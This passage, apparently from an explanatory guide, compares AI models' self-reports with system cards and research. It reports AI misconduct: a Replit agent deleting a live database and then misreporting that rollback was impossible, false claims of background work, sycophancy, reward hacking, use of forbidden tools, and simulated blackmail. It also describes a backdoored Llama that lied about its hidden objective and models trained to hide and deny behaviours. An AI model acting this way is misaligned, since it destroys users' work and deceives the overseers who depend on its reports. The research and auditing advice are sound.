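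This result is consistent with a training data cutoff of 31 August, because the model's answers still seem slightly better than guessing for July and possibly August. It is not consistent with a reliable knowledge cutoff of that date, because the model gets most questions about those two months wrong. If the system prompt had given June 2024, the test would have shown that to be wrong by a wide margin. With only 40 questions, the August figure is too close to guessing to settle much.

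### Which date to use

The latest training data cutoff in any of the developer's documents is the right date for checking whether a model could have seen an exam or a document in training. Sonnet 4.5's reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025, but its training data ran until July, so it could have seen an exam published in April. Using the January date would make a good result on that exam look more impressive than it is.

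A buyer comparing models for recent knowledge should start with the reliable knowledge cutoff on each model's reference page. If the developer gives only a cutoff date without defining it, as OpenAI does, the buyer should assume that the model's knowledge of the last few months before that date is less complete. Testing the models on the buyer's own subject is a better guide than either kind of date.

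The date in the system prompt helps predict when a model will decline to answer or add a warning. Operators should compare that date with the reference page whenever they change models.

None of these dates helps a user who doesn't realise that the answer has changed. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed attention. Its answer used older, less protective American thresholds and omitted that the EU had made that level its limit in February 2024. It included no caveat about how current the information was. Users with questions like this need an up-to-date official source and should ask the model to search for one, because a model with search may not detect that the question depends on the date.

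When the developer publishes no cutoff date, a model's own answer can suggest where to begin testing, but not much more. DeepSeek-R1's answer, July 2024, matched the date of the break that Pęzik and colleagues found in its score, but OpenChat 3.5's answer, September 2021, was sixteen months before its last break.

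## Comparing accounts of what the model can do

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Can you translate this 300-page contract into Polish and email it to me tonight?" The right answer depends on how well the model writes Polish, whether the product accepts such a long file and can send email, and whether the model will translate this contract without a serious mistake. A model may answer "yes" only because it writes Polish well. An auditor should separate these questions before comparing the answer with the documentation, because developers cover them in different places.

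| Question | Where to look | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| What can the underlying model do? | Capability tests in the system card, independent benchmarks | Whether better prompts or tools would get more out of it |
| What does this product let it do? | Help pages, release notes, the published system prompt | Whether the feature is working in this conversation |
| Will it succeed at this task? | Scores on similar tasks, the model's own forecast | How far this task differs from the tested ones |

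### What the product lets the model do

Models both overstate and understate what their products can do. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin reported that the agent told him a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. This explanation is plausible, since a model cannot infer which backups a company keeps from general knowledge of databases. A user who believed the agent might have spent days rebuilding data that Replit still had.

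Chatbots have also promised too much by telling users they were working on something in the background when nothing was running. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, lists this as a category of deception. It reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Both figures cover all the categories, including invented citations and false reports of what a tool returned. OpenAI gives no separate rate for false claims of background work, so 1.6% is only an upper limit on how often its monitors caught GPT-5.2 Thinking making them.

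The monitors were automated systems that read the model's written reasoning in large samples of pre-release conversations. They may have missed some false promises. If the model also assumed in its reasoning that it could work in the background, there would have been no conflict with its reply for a monitor to detect.

The same promise can be true in another product. ChatGPT Voice, for example, passes harder questions to a second model in the background. A user can check the help page or look in the app for signs of a running task. If there are no such signs, it is better to ask for the work immediately than to wait.

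A help page can correctly describe what a model can generally do even when that feature has failed in a particular conversation. OpenAI tested one such situation by asking models questions about charts after removing the images. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 Thinking attempted an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. With a looser format, the rates were 54% for GPT-5.2 and 34.1% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 prioritizing the format instructions over admitting that it had no image. Users who ask for a bare number therefore have reason to also give the model a way to report that something is missing.

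### Estimates of general ability

Readers can compare the model's estimate of its general ability with published scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An ECI value means little by itself, but Epoch AI has fitted a curve to each benchmark that gives a model's expected score at any ECI value.

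Variengien's December 2026 experiments, described earlier, found that recent models underestimated their abilities. They also found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 give similar estimates of their own ECI, although their measured scores are not similar. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts Fable 5.2 and Astra at the top of the index, while Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap tier. If both Claude models guess too low, Fable 5.2 must be further off. Variengien's experiments were quick, so the finding that the two models give similar estimates is more reliable than any exact figure for the error.

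A model may be able to solve very hard problems without knowing that it can. Variengien points out that developers train these models on millions of attempts at such problems, yet the models seem to remember nothing about how well they did. This makes sense because reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely, but doesn't require the model to store a record of its results.

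The model may instead base its estimate on text about earlier systems, as it often does with its name and cutoff. That estimate will be too low as long as new models keep improving. Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 come from the same company and were probably trained on much of the same text, which would explain why their estimates are so close.

An auditor who wants to know a model's general level should therefore use the published scores and disregard the self-report. But a high score doesn't guarantee good work. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

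### Calibration and discrimination

Before handing over a particular job, a user may ask the model how likely it is to succeed. These forecasts can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. Of all the tasks to which a calibrated model gives a 70% chance, it completes about 70%. If p is the forecast, and y is 1 when the model succeeds and 0 when it fails, then for every value of p:

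P(y = 1 | p) = p

The simplest measure of miscalibration is overconfidence, the average forecast minus the success rate. Forecasts that are too high on some tasks and too low on others can cancel out in this measure, so researchers also sort forecasts into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n<sub>m</sub> / N) × |success rate<sub>m</sub> − average forecast<sub>m</sub>|

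Here N is the number of tasks, n<sub>m</sub> is the number in bin m, and the sum runs over all the bins.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher forecasts to the tasks the model will complete than to those it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Pick one completed task and one failed task at random, and AUROC is the chance that the completed one had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half:

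AUROC = P(p<sub>completed</sub> > p<sub>failed</sub>) + ½ P(p<sub>completed</sub> = p<sub>failed</sub>)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Suppose two imaginary models each attempt 50 tasks. Both forecast 80% success on average and both complete 30 tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 80% on all 50 tasks | 90% on 30 tasks, 65% on 20 |
| Tasks completed | 30 of 50 | 25 of the 30, and 5 of the 20 |
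| Overconfidence | 20 points | 20 points |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Model A's result is unlikely to be due to bad luck. If its true chance of success had been 80% on every task, it would have completed 30 or fewer in less than one of every 1,000 such sets. A user can correct for the overconfidence by reading "80%" as 60%, which reduces the ECE on these tasks to zero. But the corrected forecast is the same for every task, so it gives the user only the average success rate.

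Model B is just as overconfident, but its forecasts are much more useful. When it forecasts a 90% chance of success, it succeeds about 83% of the time, and when it forecasts 65%, it succeeds only 25% of the time. A user who knew this would do the 65% tasks themselves or check the model's work on them closely. With only 50 tasks, all these success rates are rough. Even the overall rate of 60% could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

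### Forecasts before and during a task

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before proposing an answer. The models did well on the kinds of question they had trained on, but this ability carried over only partly to other kinds, where their predictions were poorly calibrated.

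*LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (2026) offers a possible reason. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten open models to forecast their accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. The forecasts followed the models' true accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on other subjects they followed consistency, meaning how far a model's possible answers concentrate on a single option. A model could plausibly detect its own consistency, because that is a fact about the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. A model that reliably gives the same wrong answer would forecast high accuracy, so this kind of training may not help with the mistakes that users are least likely to suspect.

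Coding tasks are a harder test because success can depend on many steps. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning so that the models could not solve a task before forecasting. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better, except among the Claude models, which improved on both measures.

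Barkan and colleagues then tied the forecasts to gains and losses. In each of 512 trials, a model received nine offers of work, one after another, and could accept or decline each. It earned a dollar for a success and lost a dollar for a failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had an even chance of being able to do each one, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. All earlier offers and results stayed in the conversation.

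Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline offers, and by the fifth it was accepting about half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made roughly no profit. Even the models that became more selective still forecast success more than half the time on average after repeated failures. Their choices were reasonable given their forecasts, so the losses came from forecasts that were too high. Users therefore have a reason to tell a model how it did on earlier tasks, although the benefit varies a lot between models.

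Results were even less encouraging on longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to several files. One session of a model wrote a solution. Other sessions of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began, with read-only access to the code, or afterwards, with access to the proposed solution.

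| Model | Tasks completed | Average forecast, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the solution seems to have made the forecasts slightly worse at separating successes from failures. None of these differences is statistically significant, but they are in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a neat-looking solution raises the model's confidence and draws attention away from how hard the problem is. In one case, Gemini's forecasts averaged 99% before the work began, which left almost no room to separate successes from failures.

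Both groups of researchers also asked the models partway through a task how likely they were to succeed. In Barkan and colleagues' test on 499 software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. The models and methods differed, which could explain the opposite results. As the work went on, most OpenAI models in the first test and Gemini in the second got better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, but the Claude models ended up worse at this in both tests. Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it completed than on those it failed, so the drop did not predict failure.

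Asking a model how well it did after it finishes a task may not help either. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes a study that compared four chatbots with people on trivia, predictions and a drawing game. People who did worse than they expected usually lowered their estimates afterwards. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14. The researchers collected their data over two years ending in 2025, so the chatbots were much weaker than current ones.

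*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also asked models for their confidence after they answered. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on hard exam questions and scored each model's calibration as 1 minus its ECE. In a separate test, the model answered a question and then said "yes" or "no" when asked if it knew how to solve it. It scored a point if it was right and said "yes" or was wrong and said "no".

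Either score can overstate how well a model knows its limits. A model that always stated its average accuracy would get a perfect calibration score by giving every question the same confidence. In the yes-or-no test, a model that always answered "yes" would get a score equal to its accuracy, so a more accurate model could rank higher without knowing its limits any better. The best model beat the human average on the benchmark as a whole, but most models fell well short of people in the two categories that contain these tests.

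Some evidence suggests that models can use their confidence better than they can state it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* describes experiments that tested whether models could strategically use knowledge of their own internal states, without relying on what the models reported. Models released since early 2024 showed increasing signs that they could assess and act on their confidence in their answers to factual and reasoning questions. These abilities were limited, and answering short questions is very different from programming for several hours. Still, a model that states its chances of success poorly may have useful information about them.

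### Why a model can underestimate itself and still be overconfident

Variengien's results seem to conflict with those of Barkan and Kaddour, but estimating general ability is a different problem from forecasting success at one task. To estimate its ECI, a model has to compare itself with other models, and most of the models described in its training data are older. To forecast success at a task, it can use the task itself, which may seem clear and familiar even when the difficulty lies in a detail it has missed.

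Epoch AI's curves can put both errors on one scale. Suppose a model's estimate of its own ECI corresponds to a score of 30% on some coding benchmark, and its real score is 45%. If someone asks it to forecast its chance of success on each of the benchmark's tasks, one at a time, the forecasts might average 70%. The model would have underestimated its general level by 15 points and overestimated its success on the tasks by 25. It could give both estimates because nothing makes it check that they agree.

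How overconfident a model appears also depends on the choice of tasks. Developers and researchers favour benchmarks that current models often fail, since an easy one would not distinguish between models. A model that forecast about a 75% chance of success on every task would look badly overconfident on SWE-bench Pro and underconfident on tasks it nearly always completes. An auditor should therefore measure overconfidence on the kind of work the user will assign.

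Variengien also used newer models, from late 2026, than the coding studies, which used models from 2025 or earlier. The newest models may be less overconfident on single tasks, or they may complete so many of the old benchmark tasks that the same high forecasts are now more accurate, but either possibility would need testing.

### When a warning adds to the average score

For most tasks, the best starting point is the success rate in the system card or an independent test on similar work, with similar tools and settings. If a card gives 60% for comparable tasks and the model forecasts 90%, the user's estimate should stay close to 60% unless the model's forecasts have a good record. A forecast is more informative when it differs from the model's usual forecasts. In the invented example, Model B's forecast of 65% is a strong warning because its other forecasts are all 90%.

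A model's warning can be useful even when the probability attached to it is not, if the warning identifies something the user can check. One of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The model's initial forecast of success was 45%, and its stated reason was that it might not know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the browser's underlying software. The forecast rose to 82% after the model saw a plausible solution, but that solution failed. A programmer could have used the warning to look up the setting's name before the work began, while an average in a model card could not have identified what to check.

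The wording of the request can bring out more of these specific warnings. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing session to look for bugs instead of judging whether the solution was correct, overconfidence fell for all three models. In one case, the estimated chance that a one-line fix would work was 85% in an ordinary review. It was 25% in the bug-hunting review because another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and the fix failed. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

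For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, looking for bugs lowered the forecasts by almost the same amount on completed and failed tasks, which improved its calibration but not its discrimination. The researchers improved calibration much more with a simple statistical correction, which reduced the ECE of the ordinary reviews to 0.01. With an AUROC of only 0.58, the corrected forecasts must still have been little help to a user deciding which solutions to accept. For Gemini and Claude, the forecasts fell further on failed tasks, which suggests that the reviews found real problems, although the sample was too small to be sure.

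A second model's agreement is weaker reassurance than it seems. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Nearly all the predictions were optimistic, so the models were mostly making the same mistake.

A model's warnings about the current conversation deserve more attention than general ones. If a model reports that a file won't open, that it has no permission to run the tests or that the search tool keeps returning errors, it is describing a problem that the model card could not have covered. The user can usually confirm it in a minute. A general statement that the model "may make mistakes" adds nothing to the card if the model attaches it to every task, however easy.

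## Comparing accounts of how the model fails

System cards report many failures as rates, such as how often a model invents a fact, claims to have finished work it hasn't done, or gives in to a user who disputes a correct answer. A user can ask the model for the same figures. Its answer would be most useful where no card gives a figure, which is often the case because developers test only a fraction of the situations in which people use their models.

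In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar measured how models behaved, asked the models to predict that behavior, and compared their predictions with others that required no self-knowledge. They tested six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model once with reasoning off and once with a low level of reasoning, for twelve entries in total.

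### How the test works

Each of the nine evaluations measures a rate for the model in several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, such as astronomy. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on the subject, and whenever it is right, the user insists that another option is correct. The rate is the share of right answers that the model abandons.

The model predicts a rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition also scores 0. The score shows whether a model predicts higher rates where it fails more often, even if its estimates are all too high or too low.

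Even a perfect predictor could not reach a correlation of 1, because a rate based on 20 questions depends partly on luck. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation the measurements allow. They simulated pairs of repeat measurements, calculated how well each pair agreed (the reliability), and took the square root. A reliability of 0.64, for example, gives a ceiling of 0.8. They left out 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because the reliability was below 0.5 or the model never showed the behaviour.

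The table gives the average correlation for three kinds of prediction. "Plain self-report" means the model had only a description of the situation. "Exact items" means it saw the actual test questions first. The last column uses the average measured behaviour of the other models instead of the model's answers.

| Evaluation | What the researchers measured | Plain self-report | Exact items | Other models' behaviour |
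|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Differences in decisions by age, sex and race | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| PropensityBench | Use of a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.46 |
| Capability | Correct exam answers | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.83 |
| Sycophancy | Correct answers abandoned after pushback | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.89 |
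| τ² policy | Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| τ² transfer | Passing the customer to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.73 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks and similar acts in simulations | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| Average | | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.53 |

### Whose behaviour the answers describe

A plain self-report is almost no help in predicting where a model will fail (+0.04). Self-predictions improved when the models saw the exact questions (+0.24), but the models did just as well when the researchers showed them the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general" (+0.28). That small difference could easily be chance. The average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still (+0.35).

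That last comparison puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because averaging several answers cancels out some of their random errors. In a one-to-one comparison, which avoids this problem, a model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with another model's, so they described both models' behaviour almost equally well.

Records of past behaviour didn't give models an advantage over an outside analyst either. When a model was given its measured rates for some conditions, its predictions for the other conditions scored +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, scored +0.28.

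The best predictor, at +0.53, was how other models had behaved. Models tend to find the same exam subjects hard and to give way under the same kinds of pressure. But predicting from other models failed completely on the airline's rules, where models differed much more in which rules they broke. An auditor can therefore learn a lot from similar models about sycophancy on exam questions, but not about an agent's compliance with company policy.

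Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject when asked how often it would abandon a correct answer under pushback. In the study's example, it also predicted 0% when the question was about a capable AI assistant. Its measured rates varied between subjects, so its prediction about itself was wrong for at least some of them. The other models' behaviour scored +0.37 as a predictor of which subjects were worst for Llama, while Llama's own predictions scored +0.20 once it had seen the exact questions. If a system card gave a sycophancy rate for Llama and Llama's own answer was "never", the card would clearly be the better source.

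Rewording the question didn't help much. In some casual or slang versions, Llama said that it would sometimes give in, but its answers didn't show where. Other models also predicted Llama's exam results better than it did. In a preliminary part of the study, six models, including Llama, predicted how well Llama, identified by name, would do in each subject. The other five models' predictions correlated with its results at between +0.29 and +0.50, compared with +0.07 for Llama's own.

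### The flattering shift

Models described themselves more favourably than they described AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, answers about "you" were on average 15 percentage points lower than answers about AI agents in general, and 9 points lower when the models had seen the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, answers about "you" were 7 points higher with the plain question, so the models were not simply giving lower numbers for themselves.

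The 15-point average shift should be interpreted carefully because a more flattering answer was not always less accurate. The largest shift, 32 points, was on reward hacking, where the models' answers about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their answers about AI in general were 31 points too high. Without that evaluation, the average shift is about 11 points. Blandfort and Pawar also added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

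The way a question describes the behaviour also affects the model's prediction. One small Gemini model predicted on average that it would choose the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time. When the question explained that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its average prediction fell to zero. A neutral description is therefore more likely to get a usable estimate than one that sounds like an accusation.

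### Larger models and the limits of the study

The frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models' (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17). This is not a detectable gain, but the interval is too wide to rule out a modest one. The researchers had hoped to show that any gain was smaller than 0.05 but could not. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to give somewhat better self-reports, though with so few entries the trend could be chance.

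The comparison by size also used only four of the evaluations, all short text exchanges. On the longer tasks, some frontier models never misbehaved, so there was no misbehaviour to predict. Those models may be safer, or they may have recognised the test, and the study's results don't show which. The study used only public tests and low levels of reasoning. The public tests should, if anything, have made prediction easier, because models may have read about them in training.

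When nobody can measure the behaviour directly, *Strangers to Themselves* recommends using measurements of a similar model or asking about AI agents in general. The best-calibrated way to ask was to show the model the exact situation and ask what capable AI agents would do in it. Those answers were 2 points too low on average, compared with 19 for plain self-reports, but individual predictions still missed the measured rate by an average of 24 points. This may be accurate enough to decide which situations to test first, but not to replace a missing figure in a card.

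The researchers had another model write new test scenarios from a description, ran the target model on them, and used the results to predict its behaviour on the real tests. The predictions were weak overall, with an average correlation of only +0.14, although the correlation reached +0.56 for agentic misalignment.

### Comparing models with one another

A buyer comparing several models may want to know which is the most cautious. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether the models' self-descriptions can answer that. The 25 models came from 17 developers, and each responded 30 times to 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Contreras grouped the answers into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

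The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of them. The correlation between how models described themselves and how people rated them averaged 0.09. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with ratings by three AI judges, so they were not just noise.

Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded. Self-descriptions matched people's ratings somewhat better on verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, though with only 25 models even that could be chance. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably longer replies, so the raters may have been responding to habits such as unrequested disclaimers and offers of further help.

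The models' descriptions were very consistent from one run to the next, but this doesn't show that they were accurate, because a model can learn a stable way of describing itself that has little to do with its behaviour.

A developer who checks a model's self-descriptions only against an AI judge could conclude that they are much more accurate than people would find them. For responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. This was a single comparison and only just statistically significant, so it needs repeating.

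### Questions that models answer better

Some studies have found much closer links between what models say and what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) paired each of 72 possible donation recipients with every other and asked five frontier models which of the two they preferred. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of the two a user should give money to. The rankings from the two sets of answers correlated at between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often when asked for advice concerning recipients they liked less.

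However, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, so a model can answer both the same way. The link between stated preferences and behaviour was much weaker when the behaviour was less similar to the question. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers in a reading test would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed signs of the opposite, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks, they found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

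*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a similar gap. Across seven models, a ranking fitted to each model's stated choices correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of its other choices, but the preferences did not reliably work as incentives. The form of the question also affects the result. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues criticise studies that force a model to pick one of two options, because this can make it hard to tell a real preference from an effect of the format.

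Another reason for good results is that the model can see what it has just said. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions in specific tasks and then gave them the tasks. When both were done in one conversation, intentions and related attitudes correlated with behaviour at an average of +0.40 in tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about as high as in studies of people. Answers to broad personality questions predicted almost nothing about behaviour.

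For sycophancy, the link between models' answers about themselves and their behaviour collapsed when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. The models' sycophancy varied from one conversation to another, so they had no lasting tendency to report. If a user asks a model whether it will stand its ground and then tests it in the same chat, the result partly shows whether the model is consistent with its earlier answer, and is only weak evidence of how it will treat other users.

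Specially trained models can describe some of their own habits. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) worked with versions of Qwen3-14B fine-tuned to show an unusual behaviour, such as switching to French after a secret code. They compared each version's internal activity on its training data with its activity on ordinary prompts, and used the difference as a marker of what it had learned. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to keep that marker active while the model answered general questions about itself. The training also encouraged the model to describe the behaviour in plain English instead of performing it.

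The researchers asked each version 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier method that used one adapter for every model. The answers seem to reflect what the model learned, not just what was in the training data. For the French code, the success rate stayed below 10% until the model had properly learned to switch, then rose above 50%, even though the training data stayed the same.

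Still, 29% of all answers confidently described a wrong behaviour (59% with the earlier method). The adapter was trained on example answers that began with "Yes" and then described something unusual, which may bias it towards reporting unusual behaviour. It also requires the model's weights and fine-tuning data, so a company could use it to check a model it had fine-tuned, but a ChatGPT user could not.

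These findings are compatible with the poor results in *Strangers to Themselves* because the questions were different. A preference between two charities, or a habit that training has just added, can influence a single answer, but a failure rate covers conversations that the model can't see. The donation study also didn't check whether other models' preferences would have predicted the advice equally well.

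### Explanations after a particular failure

When something goes wrong, users often ask the model why. On 11 August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. After the account returned, users asked Grok why it had been suspended. According to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), Grok told some of them that X had suspended it for saying that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. It told others that the cause was a technical bug, X's policy on hateful conduct, or wrong answers that users had reported.

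Musk replied that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know why it had happened. Gizmodo (2025) reported that X had vaguely blamed "inappropriate posts", while RTHK found no official explanation. Musk had an interest in playing the incident down, and he didn't specify the error. Neither he nor Grok gave an account that outsiders could check.

Musk was very probably right about the information Grok had, though. The reason for a suspension is in X's moderation records or known to its staff. Unless someone gave Grok that information, its explanations could only be guesses based on its training or on public posts, which were full of theories. One explanation may have been correct, but nothing in the answers showed which.

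When a model makes a mistake in its own work, the conversation may contain a record of what happened. A coding agent can list the commands it ran, and a user can compare the list with the log. The agent's explanation of why it ran them is much harder to check and may be wrong, as when Lindsey got a model to say it had meant to write an out-of-place word.

A model's stated reasons for refusing a request can mislead in the same way. In the donation study, three models said they had to remain neutral in 27–30% of their refusals involving the recipients they liked least, but in only 1–2% of those involving the recipients they liked most. A user who received one such refusal would see an appeal to neutrality and could not tell that the model's preferences were involved without comparing many refusals. An auditor should therefore treat a model's account of why it failed as a list of possible causes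 to investigate.

### Admissions and denials

Models tend to describe themselves favourably, so their admissions of fault are often more trustworthy than their denials. This depends on how often the model reports faults it doesn't have.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested three ordinary models for false confessions. They asked the models about four bad habits, such as inventing citations, that none had been trained to show. Llama 3.3 70B confessed in answer to 17.5% to 20% of the questions on each habit, while two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. Llama is also the model that claimed never to give in to pushback, so a model can confess too readily on one subject and deny too readily on another.

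The researchers also questioned a version of Llama that had a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. It answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" but no when asked if it had a "secret objective". It answered no to 8 of the 11 questions about this objective whose true answer was yes, and falsely answered that it wanted to take over the world. The ordinary Llama, which had no hidden objective, also answered yes when asked if it had one, so an auditor could not use that answer to tell whether the model had a hidden objective.

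To see how much the false confessions matter, suppose that one model in ten has a certain fault, and that a model with the fault admits it 30% of the time, roughly as often as the Llama with the hidden objective.

| How often a model without the fault confesses | Chance of the fault after an admission | Chance of the fault after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, similar to Llama | 14% | 9% |
| 2.5%, similar to the Qwen models | 57% | 7% |

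The chance that the model had the fault was 10% before anyone asked. An admission from a model that rarely admits to faults it doesn't have is a good reason to investigate, while an admission from a model like Llama barely raises the chance. A denial barely lowers it in either case, because most models with the fault would also deny it.

Results on PropensityBench show that models' predictions of their own behavior can be far from accurate. When Blandfort and Pawar asked how often models would use the forbidden tool, all twelve entries flatly denied that they would. The denial was correct for GPT-5.5, which never used the tool in the test, but nine of the other entries did use it, at an average rate of about 42%.

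An auditor can estimate how often a model falsely confesses by also asking it about similar faults it is known not to have. A model that abandons correct answers when a user objects may also falsely accept blame when a user insists that it did something wrong. An admission that the model volunteers, or gives in reply to a neutral question, is therefore more convincing than one that follows an accusation.

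A model's reasoning, when visible, is also worth reading. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. Another AI model that read their reasoning was 82% accurate at judging whether they were lying, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods that used internal activity or answers to follow-up questions scored between 50% and 65%. The researchers had built these models to mention the hidden behaviour in their reasoning, so accuracy would probably be lower for a model that learned to deceive in some other way.

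A model's silence about a failure is also weak evidence that the failure doesn't occur. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small Qwen model that had learned to report its failures and trained it further on number puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated this training 20 times. The resulting models had similar skill, solving between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Each falsely claimed success in between 9% and 28% of its failures.

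Tiny differences in training were enough to cause this. When Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which should make no difference mathematically, the share of failures the models admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. Most of the experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, and a developer that rewards honest reporting may get steadier results. But a customer whose provider has moved to a new snapshot shouldn't assume that the new one reports its failures as reliably as the old one, even if both score the same on the tasks.

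## Settling a disagreement with a test

Suppose a company uses an imaginary coding agent whose system card reports false claims of completion in 2% of tasks. When the company asks the agent how often it claims to have finished work it hasn't done, it answers "almost never". The card is probably the better source, but it describes the developer's tasks, and the company wants to know about its own. It can find out in six steps:

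1. Restate both accounts as claims about the same system and the same quantity. "Almost never" predicts nothing until it has a number, so the company takes it to mean 0.1% of tasks. It also checks that the card's 2% is a share of all tasks, not just of those the agent left unfinished, and that it concerns the snapshot and settings the company uses.

2. Write down what each account predicts. In 300 tasks, the card predicts about six false claims, and the agent's answer predicts none or perhaps one.

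3. Choose a test on which the predictions differ. A coding benchmark would be no use here, because an agent can report its work honestly at any level of skill.

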